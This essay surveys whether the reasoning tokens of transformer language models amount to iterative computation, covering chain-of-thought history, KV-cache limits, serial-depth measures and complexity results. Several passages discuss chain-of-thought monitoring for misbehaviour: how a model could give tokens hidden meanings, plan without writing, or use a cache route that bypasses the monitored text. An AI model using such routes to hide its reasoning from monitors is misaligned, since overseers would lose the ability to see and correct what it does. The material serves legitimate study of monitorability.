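# Whether Intermediate Reasoning Tokens in Language Models Constitute Iterative Computation

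## How does a language model produce intermediate text, and what would make that iteration?

Reasoning tokens are the text that a large language model generates after it receives a question and before it gives its final answer. This text often looks like someone's working on paper, with partial sums, doubts and second attempts. Researchers disagree about what it does. Some think it is the working memory of a computation that proceeds in rounds, while others suspect that the resemblance to such a computation is partly or wholly superficial. They disagree partly about facts about trained models and partly because they use the word "iteration" for several different things.

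### From a question to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large models in use today are transformers, a kind of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its place in the text. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention updates the vector at each position using a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with more weight on positions that score as more relevant. A small sub-network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines how probable each possible next token is.

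All of this depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while a deployed model generates text. One run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one new token. The software around the network may take the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. The forward pass itself involves no chance, so two answers to the same question part ways only where sampling happens to pick different tokens. The software then appends the new token to the context, which is all the text the model can read at that moment, and runs the network again. (Real systems avoid redoing old work by storing results from earlier positions in a key-value cache.)

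Kolaitis and Sengupta express this as one function that takes in its own growing output. Let F stand for the whole network, from the text it reads to the token it produces. Then:

```
text(0) = the question
text(i) = text(i-1) followed by F(text(i-1))
```

The process ends after a set number of steps, or when the network produces a token that marks the end.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) prints two responses to a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. In one, the model directly answered 27, which is wrong. In the other, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The forward passes that produced the direct answer had only the question and a few uninformative words to work from. By the time the model produced the 9, the written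 steps had added to the context the number of apples left after lunch, which the question doesn't state.

The model may well have computed the 3, stored it and then used it, but the example doesn't prove this. A network could also arrive at 9 by some other route inside its layers and write out the sums without using them.

### How the practice developed

Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, found informally that they could get it to produce intermediate text before answering. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a bibliography with dates by the writer Gwern, lists posts from that year in which people did this.

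Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, turned the idea into a training method. They argued that because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, the network cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before answering. They therefore trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the training text records that 9 + 7 gives a 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives an 8 and a carry of 0, and then the answer, 86. The models trained on numbers of up to eight digits. On nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved steadily with size.

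Wei and colleagues dropped the special training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt and found that a large enough model would imitate them. This method, which they named chain-of-thought prompting, more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

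Both methods required people to decide in advance what the written steps should look like. Nye and colleagues chose the algorithm or the trace format that the training text followed, and Wei and colleagues wrote their eight examples by hand. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, loosened that requirement because a program can often check the final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained this way to use its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek published more details of its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout that put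 the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, but it did not constrain what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the responses grew steadily longer.

Kolaitis and Sengupta observed in August 2026 that most modern language models use intermediate reasoning of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent progress to post-training techniques and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. It also notes that reasoning systems can fail by producing irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive chains, so more text does not guarantee more useful work.

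### What a loop is

Programmers have a fairly exact idea of iteration. A loop has a state, meaning some stored values; an update rule, which computes the next state from the current one; and a stopping condition. Parity makes a good example because it is so small. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, this program computes it:

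```
parity = 0
for bit in [1, 0, 1, 1]:
    parity = parity XOR bit
```

XOR gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. The state is the single value `parity`, which starts at 0 and becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1 as the program reads the four bits. The program stops after the last bit, and the answer is 1. It doesn't need to store anything else, however long the string is. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) also treats the task as a two-state machine that makes one comparison at each step.

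Suppose a language model receives the same string, writes "1, 1, 0, 1" and then answers 1. Its text matches the successive states of the program exactly. Now suppose it answers 1 without writing any steps, as the prompt in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) requires by allowing only a single answer field. That correct answer is no evidence of a loop, because a guess would be right half the time, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that a two-layer transformer can compute parity, though a one-layer transformer cannot.

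Written steps can also compute parity by different methods. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes a chain that combines the bits in pairs: 1 XOR 0 gives 1, 1 XOR 1 gives 0, and those two results combine to give 1. This chain has no running value, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. In a coin puzzle from Wei and colleagues, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. This is also a parity problem, but the worked solution counts the flips and then checks whether the count is odd. A model could therefore reach a correct answer with a running loop, a tree of pairs, a count, or no written procedure.

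### Four things that "iteration" can mean

*Repeated application* means that the same network runs again and again on its own growing output. Every language model that generates text in the way described above does this, whether it is solving an equation or printing dots. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) uses this sense when it defines a reasoning chain as the result of repeatedly applying a transformer to its own output. Repeated application is built into the software and can be confirmed by reading the code, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The dispute is about three stronger claims.

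*Serial dependence* means that a later step needs a result that an earlier step computed and wrote down. We can test for it by changing a written result and letting the model continue. Suppose we change the written 3 in the apple problem to a 4. If the answer becomes 10, the model was using the written number. If it stays at 9, the model got the answer from somewhere else. In the parity chain, changing the third value from 0 to 1 should change the final answer from 1 to 0.

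Wei and colleagues ran two cruder controls. In one, the model replaced its reasoning with a row of dots, one for each character in the needed equation. In the other, it gave the answer first and then the reasoning. In both, the model did about as well as when it answered directly. These results are evidence against the idea that the benefit came merely from producing more tokens or from the prompt calling up relevant knowledge, and they fit serial dependence well. But the controls compare average scores under different prompts, so they don't show that any particular answer relied on any particular step.

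*Repeated procedure* means that the model applies the same update rule at each step, as the parity program does. Repeated application of the same weights doesn't guarantee this, because the weights can produce different behaviour depending on the context, copying a number at one point and subtracting at another. The apple problem has a subtraction followed by an addition, so its second step could depend entirely on its first without the model repeating any rule.

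To show that a model repeats a procedure, a researcher would want to see the procedure work for more rounds than the training examples contained, and ideally to find the same machinery inside the network at each round. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) refers to research on "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism that would be machinery of this sort. How the rule is stated also matters, because the tree of pairs repeats an operation by applying XOR at every node, but this is a different procedure from carrying one value along the string.

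Nye and colleagues came close to explicitly asking a model to run a loop. They had it predict the output of small Python programs by writing each line as the program would execute it, along with the current values of the variables. In one example, the program receives 8 and doubles it twice, so a correct trace shows the value going from 8 to 16 to 32. After training on such traces, the model got 41.5% of the test programs right, compared with 20% for a model trained to predict the output directly. But a Python interpreter would get all of them right, and a model that fails on more than half of them has not reliably learned to follow the rule it is writing out.

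*Corrective feedback* means that later steps detect and repair errors in earlier ones. People usually mean this when they talk about iterating on a draft, and it is different from a loop in the programmer's sense. The parity program has no corrective feedback. If a fault flips the stored bit halfway through, every later state is wrong, and so is the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction for written reasoning: a scratchpad preserves intermediate states but does not check whether each one follows from the last.

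OpenAI states that o1 learns to recognize and correct its mistakes. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often at a certain point in training, and prints a sample in which the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts over. The sample is weak evidence of repair, because the new attempt begins with the same squaring step as the old one and the printed text stops before any corrected result appears. A better test would plant a known error in the chain of reasoning and count how often the model fixes it. The test should also count how often the model changes a correct step, since a model that rewrites everything will fix some errors by accident.

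Many arguments on this subject are between people using different senses of "iterative" from this list. In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) use the word for networks that pass an internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing any output, which they present as an alternative to chain of thought. Someone who uses it to mean repeated application will object that chain of thought is iterative too. Both are right by their own definitions. Ge and Liao care about where the repetition takes place and whether each round improves on one evolving solution, and the repeated-application definition specifies neither.

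*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from "reasoning text", which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. It argues that the text is not a faithful explanation of how the model got its answer, but that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next. The first claim doesn't rule out iteration, because serial dependence requires only that later passes use the tokens earlier passes produced, whether or not they use them according to their English meaning.

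## What passes from one token to the next?

A later forward pass can use the work of an earlier one through the key-value cache or through the token that the earlier pass produced. The cache holds far more information, but only the token feeds a result back into the first layer. This limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it has to output an intermediate result.

### Up and across, but never down

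In every layer, the network turns the vector at each position into a key, which attention uses to set its weights, and a value, which goes into the weighted sum. The cache stores these keys and values.

Suppose layer 20 of a 30-layer network works out an intermediate result at the tenth word of a problem. At any later position, attention in layer 21 can read that result and pass it to the layers above. Layers 1 to 20 can't read it, because their keys and values come from vectors that don't yet include layer 20's output. Information in the cache therefore moves forward through the text and up through the layers. A second step that needs the first result has to happen in layer 21 or higher, and a third has to happen higher still, until the layers run out. A longer text gives the network more positions to work in, but each has the same 30 layers, so the chain of dependent steps can't get any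 longer.

The sampled token gets around this limit, because it depends on the output of layer 30 and the next forward pass reads it in at layer 1. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information has no other way to get from later layers to earlier ones. Suppose, very crudely, that each layer can do one step of a calculation and that the calculation has 100 steps, each depending on the one before. A single pass could do 30 steps, so the model would need four passes and would have to write down the results of steps 30, 60 and 90.

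Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. They want developers to monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehavior, which works better if a model can't plan anything complicated without writing. But their argument only covers tasks with more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform. The apple problem has two steps, and a large model has plenty of layers for both, so the argument doesn't show whether the model used the 3 it wrote. Even on a hard task, they add, some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, and a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. They think current models mostly use words as people do, because the models learned from human writing.

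The argument also assumes an ordinary transformer. MBaert (2026), in the forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, describes an exception in networks that run the same layers several times per token. If such a network reuses cache slots between rounds, the first round at one token may read what a late round computed at the previous token. Late results would then have a second path back to early computation, in addition to the generated token.

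### Tokens as state

*State over Tokens* treats the text as the state of a computation, in the programmer's sense. It writes the loop from the previous section as S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)), where M is one run of the model and S(k) is the whole text after k new tokens. Its central claim is that only S lasts from one run to the next.

The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory goes back to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results for yourself to find. Someone who looked at the board afterwards wouldn't see the mental arithmetic you did between words, and might not understand your abbreviations.

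The paper's other example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you write the existing numbers in a row, write them in reverse underneath, multiply the numbers that line up, and add the products. The sixth number is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A simple function could repeatedly read the numbers written so far and append the next one. It would need every number it has written, unlike the parity program from the previous section, which needs only its latest value.

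The example's first warning is that the state need not record the whole computation. The multiplications don't appear in "1, 1, 2, 5, 14", and we can't infer the method from the numbers, because another well-known formula, which computes each Catalan number from the previous one and its place in the sequence, would produce the same text. We could distinguish the two methods only by intervening. If we changed the written 2 to a 3 and left the other numbers alone, the first method would give 47 as the sixth number and the second would still give 42. A function might also compute two numbers in each run and write only the second, so that the text read "1, 5, 42".

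The other warning is that the model may use the state differently from how a reader would interpret it. Suppose the function adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The text becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The calculation still works, but anyone who takes the numbers at face value will misunderstand it. The paper suggests that a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" could work as a code in the same way. The example gives no evidence that trained models use such codes, and Korbak and colleagues expect that for now they mostly don't.

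### Are the tokens really the sole carrier?

The cache also lasts from one run to the next, but *State over Tokens* points out that it contains nothing the model wouldn't recompute from the tokens. A forward pass involves no randomness, so if the software deletes the cache and runs the same text through the network again, it gets the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

But the whiteboard analogy omits the results a network computes without writing them down. After losing your memory, you would have to redo any unwritten arithmetic within the next ten seconds. A network's newest position can read the results of work done at every earlier position without repeating that work in its own layers, whether the software keeps the cache or rebuilds it. Suppose that when the model wrote the 3 in the apple problem, its lower layers had already added 6 to get an unwritten 9. Higher layers at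 later positions could read that 9 from the cache. A closer analogy would be a whiteboard that also shows the thoughts you had while writing each word, although you could use each thought only at a later stage of your thinking than the one at which you first had it.

The meaning of "carrier" is also a problem here. If the software always picks the most probable token, the question completely determines the reasoning text, so we could delete the text and recover it by running the model again. By the standard that rules out the cache, the reasoning tokens would then carry nothing either. They still matter because they deliver results to layer 1, where another full pass can work on them. The claim is correct if it refers to this return to layer 1, but too strong if it means that later passes can use nothing from earlier ones except their tokens.

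### How this differs from a recurrent network

Recurrent networks, an older design, handle text by keeping a hidden vector and updating it at each step. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, compare this with what a transformer does. They write h for the network's internal state and o for the token derived from it. Leaving out the new input at each step, the two designs are:

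```
recurrent network:   h(t) = g( h(t-1), h(t-2), ... )
language model:      h(t) = g( o(t-1), o(t-2), ... )
```

The difference matters because o is only a partial record of h. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. You can always get the next number if you keep the last two, but if you keep only a note of whether each number was greater than 1,000, you have to start again from the beginning. On their account, chain of thought helps because the model writes out the parts of its internal state that the next step needs, so the text approximates the missing recurrence.

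The approximation differs from real recurrence in three ways. First, the text is discrete. A hidden vector could represent a slight leaning toward one answer, but the software has to pick one token, and the next pass gets only that token at layer 1. Second, the text is append-only. A recurrent network can overwrite its state, while a language model that makes a mistake can only write a correction further down, and attention can still read the mistake. Third, the text grows, so a language model can look up a number from thousands of tokens ago without having copied it forward at every step, whereas a recurrent network has to fit everything it will need into a fixed-size vector. But growth also makes the latest value harder to find, even in the parity example, where a model that has written "1, 1, 0, 1" has to pick it out from the old ones.

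### How much one token can hold

We can estimate how narrow the route through the token is. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and represents each position as 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, according to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. So:

```
one token:    log2(262,144)  =     18 bits
one vector:   1,152 × 16     = 18,432 bits
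```

The vector has 1,024 times the capacity of the token, but both capacities are upper limits. A token conveys 18 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% conveys about half a bit. There is also no reason to think a network stores a separate useful fact in every bit of its vectors.

How much a token's limited capacity matters depends on the task. In the parity problem, the running value is a single bit, which one token can easily hold. Recording a half-finished crossword takes many tokens, and the model needs a separate forward pass to write each one. Attention, by contrast, can read many vectors from the cache in a single pass.

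### Measuring the depth between tokens

Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on how long a chain of operations can get before it has to pass through a token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token.

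Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the network as a circuit of very simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number, and count the operations on the longest path. Operations that run side by side add nothing extra. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log2(n), rounded up. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9:

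```
first hidden layer:    multiply 1,              apply function 1  =  2
second hidden layer:   multiply 1,  add four 2, apply function 1  =  4
output:                multiply 1,  add four 2                    =  3
```

For Gemma 3 1B, they calculate a longest path of 4,370 + 8 × log2(T) operations, where T is the number of tokens in the context. At the full context of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion weights, has a longest path of 11,662 at its own full context. It has about 27 times as many weights as the small model but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 operations to the small model's longest path, so a long context makes the computation much wider but hardly any deeper. Generating tokens does make it deeper. With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the small model could have a path of up to about 4.5 million operations,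 though no stretch of it could exceed 4,490 without passing through a token.

These figures are upper bounds. The definition is based on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. (Without a size limit, a gigantic table of answers would count as a very shallow circuit.) Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the circuit that follows the network's own design, and a shallower one may exist.

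Slightly different rules give a much lower number for the same model. Sheffield and colleagues propose a measure, first published in September 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which each operation can be any function of two 32-bit values. This lets them pack two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one value and merge several operations into one. They also run some of the bookkeeping in parallel. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. The drop comes from the change in rules, so figures from the two measures can't be compared with each other. Using their own measure, Sheffield and colleagues find that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have got longer serial computations by having models write more.

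A long path can also consist of operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth by Redwood's measure because each of its 61 layers runs a repetitive normalization procedure twice, and each run takes about 100 operations, for a total of about 12,200. But each run works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues accept that this is a flaw in their definition.

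Both measures also depend on treating written tokens as interpretable. Under Redwood's definition, a token counts as interpretable if the model first learned it from human-understandable material and nobody has since redesigned the model to treat it as a different kind of data. Reinforcement learning could turn the chain of thought into gibberish without changing the score, so a low score doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. The definition deliberately allows this so that a company can calculate the depth before training starts.

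Training determines what a network does within the bound set by its design. MBaert gave several OpenAI models long lists of simple operations on variables and asked for a final value, with the models' written reasoning switched off. At a 50% success rate, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could handle lists about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert later discovered that Astra could guess some of the answers by statistical shortcuts. On new versions of the test designed to block these, Astra still outperformed the other models by a factor of roughly three. MBaert suspects that Astra might have a hidden route through a shared cache, but a model could also improve this much by learning to use the same depth better, and the test can't distinguish between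 these explanations.

### Discarding the cache and most of the text

If the text is the state, a model should be able to continue after losing its cache. Deleting most of the text along with the cache would test this better than deleting the cache alone, after which the network would rebuild it from the text.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) does this with a method called Delethink. The model reasons for about 8,000 tokens. The software then clears the context and the cache, and starts a new context with the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (in case they contain a plan), and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000 tokens and the process repeats, up to a total of 24,000. Each time, the network processes the surviving text without most of what originally came before it, so the new keys and values differ from the old ones. Any result that existed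 only in the old vectors is lost unless the network can work it out again from the remaining text.

The main experiments used R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. Before any special training, it did about as well with the deletions as without them. Aghajohari and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning with the deletions in place, and it matched or beat a version trained normally with the same 24,000-token limit. A version with a limit of 8,000 tokens and no deletions did 5.5% worse, so the model benefited from the later chunks. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, it solved 49% of the 2024 AIME problems. Its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens, though it never had more than about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in view.

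Two larger models also did about as well with deletions as without, with no special training, when the chunks were 16,000 tokens long. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 problems with deletions and 159 without, and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B solved 138 both ways. With 8,000-token chunks, they did worse than normal. The small model did slightly worse when it carried over 2,000 tokens at a time instead of 4,000, and clearly worse with 1,000, although even then training raised its performance above the starting point.

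So for most of these problems, the models didn't need the vectors from distant positions, or even the distant text. This is good evidence that a stretch of text can serve as the state, but weaker evidence that models condense their progress into a compact state, as a program does. By the paper's comparison, 4,000 tokens is about ten textbook pages, which is enough room for much of the working itself, and the cache still operates as usual within each chunk. *InftyThink+* (2026) develops a different approach, in which the model summarizes its reasoning and continues from the summary, so it has to choose what to keep.

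Average scores also don't rule out that a model sometimes ignores the carried-over text and attempts the question again in each new chunk, which could still score well because several attempts are better than one. The crossword results make it unlikely that this is all that happens. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords to make the method fail, because a solver has to keep track of every word found so far, and words disappear with the deleted text unless the model writes them out again. On 7×7 grids, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well with deletions as without. On 14×14 grids, where the list of words can outgrow the carry-over, both did worse.

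## What can a transformer compute with intermediate tokens that it cannot compute without them?

Writing intermediate tokens lets a transformer carry out a longer chain of dependent operations than its layers alone allow. This matters mainly for problems that no short chain can solve. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, helps to identify these problems. Most theorems about chain of thought compare transformers with the standard classes of problem in complexity theory.

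### Circuits and classes

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth, as before, is the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how long the computation takes when gates can run in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of any length needs a separate circuit for each length n, and theorists study how fast these circuits grow with n.

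Three of the five classes relevant here are circuit classes, in which the number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0: the depth stays the same however long the input is, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, with the addition of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n.
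- L: problems that a Turing machine can solve with very little working memory, growing only with the logarithm of n. (A Turing machine is an idealized computer that has a fixed set of internal states and reads and writes an endless tape one cell at a time.)
- P: problems that a Turing machine can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Each class contains the ones before it. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Parity is also in TC0 but not in AC0, since circuits with majority gates can count the 1s. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

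### Why fixed depth is a limit

A forward pass resembles a shallow circuit. Each layer works on all positions at once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the text is. To prove that transformers stay inside TC0, researchers replace each operation in a layer with a small equivalent circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the averaging in attention is what requires majority gates, because it adds n numbers at once. The combined circuit for all the layers still has constant depth.

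The result depends on how precise the network's numbers are. Theorists usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text a thousand times as long needs only about ten more bits, or a small multiple of that. This is just enough for the network to represent a position in the text or take an average over all of it. Unlimited precision would let a single number store an unlimited amount of information, which no real machine can do. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which is more restrictive than logarithmic growth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with fixed precision and no intermediate tokens can solve only problems in AC0, so it can't count once the text is long enough.

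### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone rearranges them according to a list of shuffles. Each shuffle has five numbers, which say where the cup in each place comes from. So "2 3 1 4 5" moves the second cup to first place, the third to second and the first to third, and leaves the others alone. A model that writes the arrangement after each of four shuffles would produce the right-hand column:

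```
start                 A B C D E
shuffle 2 3 1 4 5     B C A D E
shuffle 1 2 4 5 3     B C D E A
shuffle 5 2 3 4 1     A C D E B
shuffle 2 1 4 3 5     C A E D B
```

The model needs only the previous arrangement and the next shuffle to write each line, so each step is the same small computation however long the list is. The loop works like the one for parity, but with 120 possible states instead of two.

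A model that writes no intermediate tokens could combine the shuffles in pairs. The first two are equivalent to the single shuffle "2 3 4 5 1", and the last two to "2 5 4 3 1". Neither calculation depends on the other, so the network can do both at once, then combine the results to get C A E D B. Combining in pairs takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list of shuffles will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

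A circuit can compute parity without the rounds because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so it can just count them. The order of the shuffles does matter. If we did the first two the other way round, we would get B D A E C instead of B C D E A. With four cups or fewer, a circuit can still avoid the rounds, because every shuffle breaks down into simpler operations that counting can handle. With five, no such breakdown exists, and in 1986 the computer scientist David Barrington proved the much stronger result that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of shuffles of five objects. If TC0 circuits could track five cups, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

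Li and colleagues conclude that, unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through lists of every length without writing intermediate tokens. A transformer can do it if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. They also trained small transformers on the task. Models that wrote the running arrangements did well, while those that wrote no steps were mostly around 20% accurate, about the same as guessing one number out of five. In a control, models learned to predict the running arrangements at earlier positions but didn't receive them as input. These models had much the same information in training and still failed, so the benefit came from returning the results to the input rather than from extra training data.

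### What a longer chain adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that what a transformer can compute depends heavily on how fast the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input. The paper's upper limits assume logarithmic precision. Its constructions also assume "saturated" attention, which divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a slightly more flexible form of normalization than real models use.

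If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the chain adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer stays within L. Li and colleagues lowered this limit to TC0, assuming logarithmic precision and a number format without exponents, or to AC0 with fixed precision. Their argument works because there are few possible short chains. For example, a chain of 20 binary tokens has only about a million possible values. Even though the steps in a chain may depend on one another, a circuit can try all the possible chains in parallel, check which one the network would have produced, and output the corresponding answer.

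With about one token per input token, the chain is too long for this trick, and a transformer can recognize every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in a single pass through the input, including parity and the cups. For each input symbol, the model writes a token recording the machine's new state. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine needs at most roughly n² steps to do anything a transformer can do with a linear chain.

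Li and colleagues instead have each token record the output of one gate in a circuit. A transformer that generates T tokens can then compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, even with fixed precision. But the network stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position, so each input length may need a different network. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use one network for all lengths, which is closer to how people use language models.

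If the chain can be polynomially long, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They can solve every problem in P because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine with one token per step. An ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, so no problem outside P becomes solvable. Each new token requires going back over all the earlier positions, which makes the total work grow roughly with the square of the text's length. A chain of this length therefore doesn't make intractable problems tractable. Even some problems in P need n³ steps or more, which would mean at least a billion tokens for an input of a thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a large model for so long is probably impractical.

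### Tokens in place of a tape

The difficulty in imitating a Turing machine is that the machine overwrites its tape, while a language model can only add to its text. Copying out the whole tape after every step would take far too many tokens. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token instead records only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Here are five steps by a machine that starts at cell 0:

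```
step    cell    writes    moves
 1       0        A       right
 2       1        B       right
 3       2        C       left
 4       1        D       left
 5       0        E       right
 6       ?
```

The tokens don't include the "cell" column, so the network computes the machine's position by adding up the moves so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The sum is 1, so the machine is now at cell 1. The network then finds the most recent step at which the machine was at that cell. The machine was there at steps 2 and 4, and step 4 is later, so the cell contains D. The B is still in the text, but the network doesn't use it. From the symbol and the current state, the network computes the machine's next action and writes it as the next token.

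Adding up the moves is awkward because attention computes averages, not sums. Five moves that add up to 1 have an average of 1/5, while a single move to the right has an average of 1, although both put the machine at cell 1. To get around this, the network also computes 1 divided by the number of tokens counted and combines the two numbers into a vector. The vectors in this example, (1/5, 1/5) and (1, 1), point in the same direction, so they become identical when the transformer rescales them to a standard length, as transformers routinely do. Vectors for different cells still point in different directions, so attention can find earlier steps at the same cell by matching their vectors. A further term in the attention score gives the most weight to the latest of these steps.

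This construction has repeated application, serial dependence and a repeated procedure but, like the parity program, no corrective feedback. If the model once wrote "left" instead of "right", it would place the machine two cells from its correct position, and no later step would fix the error.

With no limit on the number of intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, which means it is Turing complete. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) credits the fundamental proof to Pérez and colleagues, who used an older type of transformer with separate parts for reading and writing. Most later proofs, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, assumed a form of attention that can ignore all but a few positions. The softmax attention in real models gives every position some weight, and in a long text these small weights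 can add up and outweigh the one position that matters.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to look up a single position by imitating a counter machine, which stores a few whole numbers and can only raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. Given enough time, such a machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can. Each token records which counters go up or down, and a counter's value is the number of rises minus the number of falls so far. Softmax attention is good at this kind of counting. But counts don't record order, so the method can't even recognize palindromes unless attention also accounts for the distance between tokens. With that addition, the method works for every input.

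The proof removes an important objection but still relies on idealizations. Its transformer multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length and uses internal units that switch sharply from 0 to 1. Counter machines also generally need exponentially more steps than a Turing machine for the same job, so the theorem shows what softmax transformers can eventually compute, but not what they can compute in a reasonable number of tokens.

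### How short can the chain be?

The results so far show that chains of a certain length are sufficient. Proving that they are necessary is harder, because the proof has to rule out every shorter chain. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. It proves that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input when computing parity, the median of a list of numbers, or the middle digit of a product.

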